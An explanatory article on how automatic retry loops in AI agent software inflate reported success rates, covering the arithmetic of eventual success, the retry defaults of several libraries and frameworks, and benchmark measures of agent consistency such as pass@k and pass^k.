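# How retrying until success hides the unreliability of AI agents

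## What counts as success when an agent may try again?

An AI agent is software in which a language model (a program that produces text, including instructions to other programs) carries out a task through a series of actions, such as opening files, querying a database or filling in a form. The model chooses each action based on the result of the previous one. Agents fail fairly often. When one does, the surrounding software commonly runs it again automatically, without notifying anyone, until some check accepts the result. The records then list the task as a success, so an agent that fails on a large share of its attempts can look almost faultless.

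Suppose a firm's agent reads supplier invoices and enters the amounts in the accounts. Each invoice is a task, and an attempt is one complete try at it, from the start to a result or an error. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial". A retry is any further attempt at the same invoice after the system has judged an earlier one a failure. The validator is the check inside the running system that makes this judgement, either accepting an output or triggering a retry. For invoices, it could be a few lines of code that add up the individual items and compare the sum with the stated total. The retry cap is the largest number of attempts the system allows, including the first, so a cap of three allows at most two retries.

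The retry loop is part of the harness, the software that runs a model's attempts, calls its tools and records the results. Anthropic points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the harness together. If the harness allows three attempts instead of one, the same model gets a higher success rate, even though it is no more likely to succeed on any single attempt.

The same agent can fail on an invoice and then get it right because a language model normally draws each piece of its output at random from a set of probabilities, so two attempts at the same input can diverge early and produce different results. Results can vary even with the random drawing switched off. The computers that serve the model group requests differently as traffic changes, and the grouping affects the rounding in the arithmetic, which sometimes changes which word the model picks.

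To test the rounding effect, the AI company Thinking Machines sent one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the random drawing off, and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, September 2025). All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). From the 103rd, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". An agent that takes dozens of steps has many more places to diverge, and not only because of rounding or chance. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) also blame ambiguous instructions and the agent's habit of choosing a different strategy each time. Even with the randomness taken out of their output, the three models in one of their tests each failed on repeat runs of some tasks they had solved.

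An agent's results can differ widely between runs of the same task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on ordinary business software, one model tried an expense-reimbursement task several times from identical starting states and earned 19 of 28 points in one run and none in another. In *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 12 models each worked through 73 simulated aircraft emergencies three times. In 268 of the 876 pairs of model and task (30.6%), the model succeeded in at least one run and failed in at least one other. An average can hide this variation. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs, but 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome between runs.

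### One thousand invoices

Suppose the invoice agent succeeds on 60% of its attempts, the validator detects every failure, and the retry cap is three. The firm sends in 1,000 invoices.

| Attempt | Invoices tried | Succeed | Fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| Second | 400 | 240 | 160 |
| Third | 160 | 96 | 64 |
| All attempts | 1,560 | 936 | 624 |

The firm's dashboard divides 936 by 1,000 and shows 93.6%. This is the eventual success rate, the share of tasks recorded as successes after all permitted retries. The first-attempt success rate, the share of tasks whose first attempt succeeds, is 60%. Across all 1,560 attempts, 936 succeeded, which is also 60%, so the retries did not make the agent any better at reading invoices. They added 336 successes over 560 extra attempts. More than a third of the tasks counted as successes failed on the first attempt, and of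 the 624 failed attempts, only the 64 that were a task's final attempt lower the dashboard's figure.

The general formula takes one step. Write p for the chance that a single attempt succeeds and n for the retry cap. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and the task as a whole fails only if all n attempts do, which has probability (1 − p)^n. So:

eventual success rate = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For the invoices that is 1 − 0.4³ = 1 − 0.064 = 0.936.

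| Chance that one attempt succeeds (p) | n = 1 | n = 3 | n = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 30% | 65.7% | 83.2% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 93.6% | 99.0% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 99.9% | 99.999% |

In 2026, researchers tested agents whose scores were close to each of these rows. On the cockpit tasks, DeepSeek's V4-Flash succeeded in 29.2% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in 59.4%. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) measured an average score of 90.8%, with partial credit, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on desktop-computer tasks.

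The table shows that allowing up to five attempts lifts an agent that fails on 70% of its attempts to a success rate of 83%, which many people would call decent. It also shrinks the gap between a mediocre agent (p = 0.6) and a good one (p = 0.9) from 30 percentage points to about one. An operator whose agent slipped from 90% to 60% per attempt after a software update would see the reported success rate fall only from 99.999% to 99.0%, and might well dismiss the drop as normal variation.

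Readers of the dashboard also can't work out how often a single attempt succeeds unless they know the cap on attempts. An eventual success rate of 93.6% fits an agent that succeeds on 93.6% of attempts and never retries, but it also fits one that succeeds on 75% with a cap of two, 60% with a cap of three, or 42% with a cap of five.

The formula assumes that the validator is never wrong and that attempts are independent, so the chance of success on the next attempt is still p however many have failed. If the validator accepted bad totals, some of the 936 successes would be wrong entries. Attempts are not independent if some invoices are harder than others, if a failed attempt stays in the model's input and affects the next one (the subject of *Why Retrying Fails* (2026)), or if every attempt runs into the same fault in the surrounding software.

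The published results from the cockpit benchmark allow a rough check of whether runs are independent. Based on each model's success rate, the formula predicts that the 12 models would solve an average of 71% of the tasks at least once in three runs. The actual average, calculated from the counts Yuan and colleagues report, was 54%. Some tasks were nearly impossible for a given model, so two more runs helped little. When tasks vary in difficulty, the formula therefore gives an upper limit on the share solved at least once, as long as retries give the agent no new information.

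### What 93.6% can be taken to mean

The 93.6% on the dashboard measures only how often the whole system delivers the result. Someone who sees it may instead conclude that the agent can do the task, or that it does the task dependably.

The 93.6% success rate after three attempts understates what the agent can do. In the example, the agent has a 60% chance of success on every invoice, so it can do all 1,000, and it failed three times on the remaining 64 only by chance. One success is enough to show that an agent can do a task. Researchers who want to measure this capability often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

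The 93.6% figure greatly overstates how dependable the agent is on its next attempt. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues define reliability as the probability that all k runs of a task succeed (pass^k). In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure something slightly different, which they call outcome consistency. They take the agent's success rate p on each task, compute (2p − 1)², and average over the tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The invoice agent, with p = 0.6 on every task, scores 0.04.

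Another agent might get 600 of the invoices right every time and the other 400 wrong every time. Its first-attempt success rate is also 60%, and as Rabanser and colleagues note, accuracy alone does not distinguish the two agents. The second agent has a perfect consistency score of 1, but retries don't help it, so its eventual success rate stays at 60%, while the agent that is close to a coin toss reaches 93.6%. The firm might sensibly prefer the consistent agent despite its lower eventual success rate, since a clerk could take over the 400 invoices once someone worked out which they were.

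Rabanser and colleagues tested whether models become more reliable as they become more capable, running 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task. Accuracy rose a great deal over the period, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Their reliability score combines consistency, resistance to disturbances and the quality of the agent's own confidence estimates. The size of the lag is open to argument, because they used two benchmarks and concede that their choice and weighting of metrics is subjective. That doesn't affect their practical point that an agent succeeding on 90% of tasks and failing unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant for someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable running on its own. Anthropic makes the same distinction when it describes how the purpose of a test suite changes as an agent matures, from "Can we do this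 at all?" to "Can we still do this reliably?"

It is reasonable to claim that the system delivers, and the accounts department may care about nothing else. The system has booked 936 invoices and left 64 for a person to handle. But the claim covers the agent, the validator and the cap together, and it does not carry over to other settings. If the firm gives the same agent a job where no validator can spot a failure, or where nobody can undo a botched first attempt, the success rate to plan with is 60%. Even with the validator and cap in place, a correct final state can hide errors made along the way. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes agents that retry after an ambiguous error and so repeat an action that had already gone through.

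### Retrying as ordinary engineering

Programmers were retrying failed operations long before AI agents existed, and for good reason. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, an article in the Amazon Builders' Library, explains that large computer systems seldom fail all at once. More often, a small percentage of requests fail, or all of them fail for a moment, and sending the same request again often works. The documentation for AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes a software kit for programmers in which every client retries such errors automatically. If failures are rare and brief, a retry takes little extra work and the customer never notices. The article calls what the customer gets "apparent availability" and says that retries can mask failures.

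The faults that AWS has in mind are dropped connections and overloaded servers, which aren't caused by errors in the request. An agent that misreads a total has made a mistake of its own. Microsoft's *Retry pattern*, a standard guide for cloud software, says that retrying may not be useful for failures of that sort, and gives errors in an application's business logic as an example. But agents' mistakes are partly random, so a second attempt often corrects them. Retrying is therefore worthwhile, but it also means that a method designed for connection problems now hides agents' mistakes, at failure rates far higher than a network engineer would tolerate.

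Counting only the last attempt hides earlier failures. To avoid flooding operators with alerts, Microsoft recommends that an application log early failures as informational entries and only the failure of the last attempt as an error. The error count then omits the early failures, although their details stay in the log. For the 1,000 invoices, this rule would produce 64 errors and 560 informational entries.

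## Where do retries happen, and why do they leave so little trace?

The invoice agent had one retry loop with one cap. Deployed agents often have several loops, one inside another, each with its own cap and definition of failure. At one step in the invoice agent's work, the model must return the supplier's name and the invoice total as a structured record that the accounting software can read. Anything from a dropped connection to a dissatisfied user can make that step run again.

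### From the network connection to the agent's own decisions

The innermost retry loop is in the client library, the code a model provider supplies for sending requests to its models. OpenAI's Python library and the one described in Anthropic's *Python SDK* both resend a request after a dropped connection, a timeout, a server error or a rate limit (the provider's refusal to serve a customer who is sending too many requests). Each retries up to twice by default. A February 2026 version of Google Cloud's *Retry strategy* gives a default of up to four retries for Google's library.

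The program that asked for the output receives only the last response, with a single request ID, or the last error. OpenAI's and Anthropic's libraries can log their activity, but the developer must turn logging on. Monitoring tools may miss the requests too. Anthropic warns that its library uses a modified copy of a common networking package. Tools that hook into the original, including one from the monitoring project OpenTelemetry, don't record the library's requests unless the developer adds a line of code at startup.

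In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *API Dashboard Shows More Requests Than Sent via Python SDK*, a user who had made one call found two on the provider's side, with different IDs. The model had generated a response to both. A reply said that the library retries after a timeout, so the model can finish a response that the program never receives. That fits the documented behaviour, though nobody in the thread proved it.

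A response can also arrive intact but be unusable, perhaps because a required value is missing. Instructor, a library for getting structured data out of models, handles such cases with a validation loop, described in its guide *Retry Mechanisms*. It checks the response against the developer's rules, adds any errors to the prompt ("price: ensure this value is greater than 0") and asks the model again. The guide lists a default of zero retries, so the developer has to turn the loop on. Pydantic AI, a framework for building agents, allows one such retry by default.

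Pydantic AI handles tool calls in a similar way. If the model calls the supplier database with a malformed argument, or calls a tool that doesn't exist, the framework returns an error message and lets the model try again. According to Pydantic's *Retries*, the default limit is again one retry, but each tool has its own count, which resets to zero whenever the tool succeeds. Suppose the agent looks up 20 items on an invoice and each lookup fails once before it works. The run has 20 failures in 40 calls but never exceeds the limit of one retry. Each tool name the model makes up also gets its own count, so a model that invents a different name each time never exceeds the limit either.

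LangGraph, another framework, divides an agent's work into units called nodes. *Fault tolerance*, from LangGraph's maker, LangChain, explains that a developer can attach a retry policy to a node so that LangGraph reruns the whole node after an error. The standard policy doesn't retry after several types of error that usually indicate a bug. One is the type that Python's own parser raises for malformed data, so bad model output won't necessarily trigger a retry. LangChain suggests that the developer pass an error back to the model if the model could correct the mistake.

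The model may also retry on its own. If a database search returns "supplier not found", the model can repeat the search with a different spelling. The software generally treats this as the next step of the run, so no retry counter goes up. Pydantic AI even lets a tool report a failure to the model without using any of its retry budget, and then only the general usage limits stop the model from retrying forever. The failed call stays in the conversation history, where a reader can find it.

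If the model keeps failing, some systems pass the request to a different one. This is another attempt at the same step, although Pydantic doesn't call it a retry because the framework never sends the request to the same model twice. The history keeps "only the winning response", so if a firm's preferred model stopped working, the history would show only the back-up's answers.

### When the whole run starts again

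When none of these loops fixes a failure, the whole agent run can start over. Abnormal, an email-security company, has described this happening with an agent that investigates emails and decides whether they are threats. The company used Kafka, a system that passes messages between programs, with one message for each complete run of the agent. When a run failed, the software marked the original message as handled and put the job in a retry queue. Another program later picked up the job and ran the agent again from the start. Jobs that used up their attempts went to a "dead-letter queue" for investigation.

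Abnormal considers this a reasonable design for the first version of the agent, which made only a few calls. Later versions made far more calls to models and internal services, and every call was another chance to fail. Kafka kept track of the message but stored nothing about progress within the run, so a failure near the end meant repeating all the earlier calls. Each team also had to write its own increasingly complicated recovery code.

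Abnormal moved its agents to Temporal, a workflow engine (software that keeps a long job going through crashes and errors). The developer writes the sequence of steps as a "workflow" and puts each operation that might fail, such as a request to a model, in an "activity". Temporal saves the result of every completed activity. After a failure, it reuses those results and reruns only the activity that didn't finish.

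Retrying individual steps can raise the success rate much more than retrying whole runs. Suppose an agent's runs have 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and assume that failures are independent and the software detects all of them. Only 36% of runs (0.95²⁰) finish without a failure. Allowing three attempts at the whole run raises the share of tasks that eventually succeed to 74%, while allowing three attempts at each step raises it to 99.75%. With step retries, each attempt at a step still has a 5% chance of failing, and 64% of tasks still include at least one failure, even though almost all of them end in success.

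By default, Temporal doesn't limit the number of attempts at an activity. It waits one second before the first retry and doubles the wait each time, up to 100 seconds. The list of errors it won't retry is also empty by default. When an attempt succeeds, the workflow resumes "as if the failure never occurred". If the check on the invoice record is inside the activity and raises an error, Temporal will keep asking the model for another version until one passes or a time limit expires.

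The user runs the outermost loop by pressing "regenerate" after disliking an answer. Every loop inside then starts again with its full retry budget. If the system has already recorded the first answer as a completed task, the dashboard may show two successes for a job that the agent got wrong the first time.

The table converts the documented defaults to total attempts, including the first. The dates are those of the documentation, because defaults change between versions. LangChain published the default values of LangGraph's standard retry policy in March 2025, and LangChain's *RetryPolicy* confirms that the number of attempts includes the first.

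| Software | What triggers a retry | Default cap | What remains after an eventual success | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI library | Network faults, rate limits, server errors | 3 | The last response and its ID | November 2026 |
| Anthropic library | The same | 3 | The last response and its ID | September 2026 |
| Instructor | Output that fails validation | 1 (no retries) | An event for each attempt, if a program collects them | Undated |
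| Pydantic AI, final output | Output that is invalid or empty | 2 | Error messages in the history | September 2026 |
| Pydantic AI, tool calls | Bad arguments, timeouts, unknown tools | 2, with the count reset by each success | Error messages in the history | September 2026 |
| LangGraph | Most errors in a node, if the developer sets a policy | 3 | What the last attempt wrote | March 2025 |
| Temporal activity | Any error | None | The attempt number and the latest failure | June 2026 |

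Retry settings are easy to confuse. A value of 3 allows four attempts in Instructor but three in LangGraph. Zero turns retries off in OpenAI's library but allows unlimited attempts in Temporal's maximum attempts setting.

### Twenty-seven calls for one step

When retry loops are nested, their limits multiply. Suppose the firm leaves the client library at three attempts, sets the validation loop to three, and has a workflow engine run the step up to three times. Each run then allows three attempts at a valid record, and each attempt allows three requests to the model, so this one step can make up to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests for a single invoice.

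Few steps would use all 27 calls. Instructor's *Retry Logic with Tenacity* tells developers not to report the product of the limits as the number of calls made, because each loop responds to different failures. The client library retries requests that don't get through, while the validation loop retries when a response arrives but fails the check. To succeed on the 27th call, a step would need 18 network or server faults and eight rejected records before the model produced a good one. If the provider refused every request because of a rate limit, the library would give up after three calls, the validation loop wouldn't restart it, and the total would be nine.

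In a smaller case from the same documentation, the provider refuses a request because of a rate limit, and the library resends it. The model returns malformed data, so Instructor asks again. That request fails with a server error, the library resends it, and the model returns a valid record. The provider has received four requests, but Instructor counts two attempts. A workflow engine around the step would count one, and a dashboard based on that count would show success on the first attempt.

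The first-attempt success rate therefore depends on the layer at which it is measured. Suppose there are no network faults and each of the model's records has an independent 30% chance of passing the check. With three attempts, the validation loop produces a valid record 65.7% of the time. If the workflow engine runs that loop up to three times, the success rate rises to 96.0% (1 − 0.7⁹). An engineer who distrusts the 96% and looks up the workflow engine's first-attempt rate will find 65.7%, which is still more than double the model's 30%.

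Two loops can also retry the same fault. Temporal's *Retry policy from HTTP responses* offers code that retries timeouts, conflicts, rate limits and server errors, all of which OpenAI's library already retries. Unless a team that copies the code turns off the library's retries, both loops will run. Pydantic's guide could cause a similar mix-up because it says nothing retries at the network level unless the developer adds something that does, but the OpenAI and Anthropic libraries retry twice by default. Anyone using Pydantic AI on top of either library should check which setting applies.

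### How the record disappears

Much of the information loss comes from sensible design. Abnormal's old system correctly marked a failed run's message as handled in Kafka, because the job had moved to another queue. LangGraph discards whatever a failed attempt wrote to the agent's shared state, so that the next attempt doesn't build on half-finished work. In both systems, the later result replaces the earlier one. The same happens in any database that gives each task one status field, where "succeeded" overwrites "failed" and leaves no record of the failure.

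Temporal keeps a detailed history of each workflow but leaves most failed attempts out of it. Temporal's *Events and Event History* explains that while an activity is running and retrying, the history contains only the event that scheduled it. Temporal adds the start event once the activity has succeeded or run out of retries. According to Temporal's programming reference, this event includes the attempt number and the details of the most recent failure. If an activity fails five times and succeeds on the sixth attempt, the history therefore shows that there were six attempts but includes only the last of the five errors.

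Temporal doesn't record each attempt separately in the workflow history because space is limited. A history can hold about 50,000 events, according to a post on Temporal's community forum, *When does Temporal write the ActivityTaskStarted event into workflow history?* If every attempt added its own events (scheduled, started, failed), an activity that kept failing would fill the history with repetition. An operator can still look up in Temporal how many attempts an activity has made, but only while the activity is running.

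Logs could preserve what these records drop, but they help only if someone reads them. The client libraries turn logging off by default, and Microsoft advises logging early failures as informational entries, which keeps them out of the error count. *The Agent That Refuses to Fail Loud*, a post on tianpan.co, argues that teams add retries, back-up models and automatic repairs one at a time after real incidents, until the system produces a stream of mild warnings that trigger no alert. The post is one engineer's opinion and gives no data from a named system, but the documented defaults make its account believable.

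Token totals also hide attempts. When Instructor gives up on a record, it raises an error with a list of the failed attempts and their total token use. If a retry succeeds, there is no error, so the program doesn't get that list. If the firm then stores only the tokens used per invoice, a total of 3,000 could come from one long attempt or three short ones.

Sampling removes still more. Operators often keep only a fraction of their traces (the step-by-step records of each run) because storing them all is expensive. If the firm keeps 1% at random, its sample from the 1,000 invoices will include about four whose first attempt failed. If it also keeps every run that ends in failure, it will have all 64 invoices that failed three times, but only about three of the 336 that succeeded on a retry.

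### One counter for two kinds of failure

Even a complete count of retries can mislead if it combines network faults with malformed output. Suppose the invoice step needed 400 retries in March, 300 for network faults and 100 for malformed records. In April the provider's service improves, but a prompt change makes the model worse at producing the record, so 100 retries are for network faults and 300 for malformed records. A single counter shows 400 in both months, although the model's failures have tripled.

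Rate limits call for slower sending or more capacity, while malformed records call for a change to the prompt, the required format or the model. A team with only the combined figure could spend weeks on the wrong problem. Temporal's history could make that mistake more likely. If an activity fails twice on malformed output and then once on a dropped connection before it succeeds, its start event shows only the dropped connection.

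Combining the counters made more sense when nearly all retries were for network trouble. With agents, the network is mostly fine, according to tianpan.co's *Your Retry Logic Is Teaching the Agent the Wrong Lesson*. In the post's example, an agent misunderstands a tool and gets the call right by luck one time in four. With three retries, it would succeed 68% of the time (1 − 0.75⁴), and its failures would look like a temporary network fault in the logs.

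The post gives no evidence of how the failures divide between network and agent, and the ratio surely varies between systems. It also claims that the model never receives information about its failed attempts. That is true of retries in the client library, but Instructor and Pydantic AI return the error to the model.

Separating the two counts takes some work. Instructor reports its own attempts, but its list of failed attempts includes only those whose output it couldn't parse or validate, and its events omit resent requests. Its guidance is to measure resent requests at the network level or in the provider's server logs, and to leave a missing measurement as "unknown" rather than zero.

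Measured retry rates from production agents are hard to find. The manuals give only the triggers and caps for retries. Abnormal, whose agents perform tens of thousands of security tasks a day, bases its case for changing systems on the growing cost of each restart, not on the number of restarts. The tianpan.co posts mention a back-up model carrying 12% of peak traffic and a tool needing retries on 28% of calls, but these figures are illustrative. Model providers could publish a rate for network retries, since they receive many of the repeated requests. Retries for malformed output would be harder for them to count because they look like any other new request.

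## How far apart are "succeeds at least once" and "succeeds every time"?

Deployed systems lose most traces of their failed attempts, but researchers can test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and run every task many times and keep every result. A grader replaces the validator and decides whether each attempt really succeeded.

Researchers can calculate three scores from the same runs. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt across the tasks. The other two are pass@k (at least one of k attempts succeeds) and pass^k (all k succeed), each a probability averaged over the tasks. For one task with success probability p:

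pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The first formula is the eventual success rate with k in place of the retry cap, so the invoice agent's pass@3 is the 93.6% on the firm's dashboard. Its pass^3, the chance that it gets the same invoice right three times in a row, is only 21.6%.

Pass@k comes from research on models that write computer programs. Kulal and colleagues used it in 2019, and Chen and colleagues introduced the standard way of estimating it in 2021. It suits that work because a model can easily write many versions of a program, and automatic tests can pick out one that works. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents issue refunds and change bookings for simulated customers. Pass^k suits these tasks because a shop can't send a customer ten different refunds and keep the best one. The scores in the τ-bench paper are for models that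 are now long out of date. Rabanser and colleagues report that a later check found errors in 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, so they used only the other 26.

### Estimating both scores from a few runs

Nobody knows an agent's true success probability on a task. Researchers run the task m times, count the successes c, and estimate the scores from those two numbers. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the standard formulas:

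pass@k ≈ 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of m. C(m − c, k) is the number of choices that contain only failures, and C(c, k) is the number that contain only successes.

Five runs of an agent can be paired in ten ways. If three of the runs succeed, three pairs contain two successes, six contain one success and one failure, and one contains two failures. The estimate of pass@2 is 9/10 because nine pairs contain at least one success, and the estimate of pass^2 is 3/10 because three pairs contain two.

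A simpler method, the plug-in estimate, treats the observed success rate of 0.6 as the true probability. It gives 84% for pass@2 and 36% for pass^2, rather than 90% and 30%, because it in effect allows the same run to be picked twice, and both picks then have the same outcome. On average, the plug-in estimate is therefore too high for pass^k and too low for pass@k. The formulas with C are unbiased, meaning that their average over many repetitions of the whole evaluation would equal the true value. They work only when k is no larger than m, so three runs per task can't provide an unbiased estimate of pass^8.

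Extra runs don't make up for a small number of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated a benchmark with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each. Treating the 400 results as 400 separate tasks gives a standard error (the typical size of the error in an estimate) of 2.5 percentage points. The correct figure is 7.3 points, because the 20 tasks may be easier or harder than other tasks of the same kind, and repeating them doesn't change that.

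### The same average, very different agents

Three hypothetical agents each have a pass@1 of 50%. The steady agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. The coin-toss agent has a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt. The mixed agent always solves a quarter of the tasks, never solves another quarter, and has a 50% chance on each of the rest.

| Agent | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | Pass^2 | Pass@8 | Pass^8 |
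| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Mixed | 50% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 74.8% | 25.2% |
| Coin-toss | 50% | 75% | 25% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

As k grows, pass@k approaches the share of tasks that the agent has any chance of solving, and pass^k approaches the share on which it never fails. Anthropic's description of pass@k approaching 100% by k = 10 while pass^k falls to 0% fits the coin-toss agent but not the steady agent, whose scores are the same at every k.

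The table also shows why raising the average pass@1 to the power k doesn't reliably give pass^k. For k = 8, the result is 0.5⁸, or 0.4%, which is right for the coin-toss agent but more than a hundred times too low for the steady one. Similarly, Anthropic's example of an agent with a 75% success rate passing three trials in a row 42% of the time (0.75³) holds only for a single task, or for a benchmark where every task is equally hard for the agent. If the agent always solves three-quarters of the tasks and never solves the others, its pass^3 is 75%.

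Pass^k should be calculated for each task and then averaged across tasks. Milletarì and Kundu describe an agent that has a 20% chance of success on three-quarters of its tasks and an 80% chance on the rest. Its pass@1 is 35%, and squaring that gives 12.25%, but its real pass^2 is 0.75 × 0.2² + 0.25 × 0.8², or 19%. Raising pass@1 to the kth power never overestimates pass^k, and it is correct only if the success rate is the same on every task. For k = 2, the shortfall equals the variance of the success rates across tasks.

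Cubing pass@1 to estimate pass^3 gives a large error on real benchmarks. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) ran coding agents three times on each of 284 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a pass@1 of 43.5% in the company's Codex harness. Cubing that gives 8.2%, but the model passed all three runs on 29.2% of the tasks. In a minimal harness with only a command line, its pass@1 fell to 38.0%, but its pass^3 was almost the same, at 28.9%. Codex seems to have helped mostly on tasks that the model solved only some of the time, although each pass@1 figure has a margin of error of about three points.

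### Twenty runs of 507 business tasks

Three runs per task give only a rough idea of how consistent an agent is. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested 18 models on a benchmark called Thinkingbox-Bench. They ran each of its 507 tasks 20 times, or 10,140 runs per model. The tasks come from retail, travel, car insurance, and staff support at a bank and a consulting firm. All the companies and records are fictional.

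In a typical task, a small language model plays a user who asks for something like a change to a booking. The agent must ask for any missing details, look up records, follow a written company policy and update the databases. When the conversation ends, the grader compares the databases with the one correct final state. The agent fails if it has left out a change, entered a wrong value or changed something it shouldn't have. On 30 of the tasks, the grader also checks the agent's last message to the user. Every run starts with a fresh copy of the data, so nothing carries over from earlier attempts. A run ended by a system fault counts as a failure.

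The table gives the results for six of the models. The percentages in the fifth column are calculated from the published task counts.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@20 | Pass^20, as published | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks passed in none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 241 (47.5%) | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 128 (25.2%) | 45 |
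| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 231 (45.6%) | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 68 (13.4%) | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 10.93% | 38 (7.5%) | 54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.28% | 84.81% | 11.75% | 44 (8.7%) | 77 |

Among real models, GPT-6 Astra resembles the steady agent and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 resembles the coin-toss agent. Their pass@1 scores are within a point of each other, but Astra had the same result in all 20 runs on three-quarters of the tasks, while Kimi-K3 had mixed results on four-fifths of them.

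Retries would help Kimi-K3 far more than Astra. About 70% of Astra's failed runs were on tasks that it never solved in 20 tries, so another attempt would probably have failed too. For Kimi-K3, 14% of failed runs were on such tasks. With a high retry limit and a validator that caught every error, Kimi-K3 would look like the best model in the table, although it fails on 43% of single attempts.

Anthropic advises testers that a task with no successes in many trials is usually broken. That doesn't explain most of Astra's 147 unsolved tasks, because Kimi-K3 solved 116 or more of them at least once.

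Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are too close on pass@1 to rank. Their 95% confidence intervals, which show the range of plausible values given the limited number of tasks, are 62.8–70.2% for Opus 5 and 62.2–68.5% for GPT-5.4. On pass^20 the intervals are far apart, at 43.2–51.8% for Opus 5 and 26.7–34.5% for GPT-5.4. Opus 5 had a perfect record on nearly twice as many tasks as GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4 solved more tasks at least once.

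Extra training can also raise the first-attempt success rate while barely changing the chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts. Milletarì and Kundu, who both worked on Thinkingbox, compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after a round of training on similar tasks. The training raised pass@1 from 51.7% to 60.8%. With five attempts, the difference was no longer statistically significant, and with 20 it had almost vanished. This fits their interpretation that training mainly raised the success rate on tasks the model could already solve some of the time. An operator who allowed five attempts and tracked only the eventual success rate might have missed the improvement, even though first-attempt failures fell by almost a fifth.

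### Why 11.75% is not 44 out of 507

The published pass^20 for GPT-5.2 is 11.75%, but the model passed all 20 runs on only 44 of the 507 tasks, or 8.7%. The two figures differ because they come from different estimators. With 20 runs and k = 20, the unbiased estimator gives a task a score of 1 if every run succeeded and 0 otherwise, so the average is the share of tasks with a perfect record. Li and colleagues used the plug-in estimator, which gives a task with c successes a score of (c/20)^20. A task with 19 successes then counts as 0.36 of a task, and one with 18 counts as 0.12. For GPT-5.2, these partial scores add about 16 tasks to the 44.

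Li and colleagues chose the plug-in estimate because the unbiased one gives zero to every task with fewer than k successes, which makes it hard to tell models apart on difficult tasks. But the plug-in estimate is biased considerably upward. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 90%, its chance of passing 20 times in a row is 12%, but the plug-in estimate from 20 runs averages 26%.

The published figure for Claude Opus 5, unlike the others, probably isn't a plug-in estimate. It is 47.53%, which is exactly 241 divided by 507, the share of tasks with a perfect record. Under the plug-in formula, a single task with 19 successes would have raised the score by 0.07 points, and Opus 5 had mixed results on 160 tasks. A fair comparison would set its 47.5% against 13.4% for Kimi-K3, not the published 17.60%.

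A perfect record over 20 runs doesn't prove that an agent never fails. An agent that succeeds on 95% of its attempts at a task has a 36% chance of passing 20 in a row.

Some of the variation on Thinkingbox comes from the simulated user, whose wording changes between runs and who sometimes invents facts. Li and colleagues had two language models check 19,390 of the simulated user's messages, and the models flagged 6.3% as unsupported or contradictory. Human reviewers checked a sample of the flags and agreed with only about half. The models flagged 23.9% of the messages in conversations with GPT-5.2 and 1.7% in those with Opus 5, so the simulated user may have caused part of GPT-5.2's inconsistency. The simulated user is always cooperative, which real users may not be. Li and colleagues don't claim that the tasks are representative of office work.

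### What Princeton's consistency score measures

Thinkingbox compares models on one set of tasks at one time. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University studied the trend over time and found that reliability rose much less than accuracy. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant work such as web research. *Key Findings*, a summary on the project's website, describes the gap between pass@k and pass^k as substantial for every model.

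Their outcome-consistency score, the average of (2p − 1)² over the tasks, is closely related to that gap. The difference between pass@2 and pass^2 on a task is 2p(1 − p), which is the chance that two runs of the task give different results. A little algebra then gives:

outcome consistency = 1 − 2 × (pass@2 − pass^2)

Outcome consistency measures how often two runs agree, whether both succeed or both fail. On Thinkingbox, the model MiniMax-M2.5 failed all 20 runs on 504 of the 507 tasks, which would give it a score above 0.99.

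This is deliberate, because Rabanser and colleagues wanted measures of reliability that don't depend on accuracy. But it means that a more dependable agent may not score higher. If an agent's success rate on every task rises from 10% to 50% and then to 90%, its outcome consistency falls from 0.64 to 0 and then returns to 0.64. Meanwhile, its pass^5 climbs from almost nothing to 59%, which most customers would call a great gain in reliability.

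The same property could help explain another Princeton finding, that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Some of the smaller models may be consistent because they fail the same tasks every time. Rabanser and colleagues suggest another reason, that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more.

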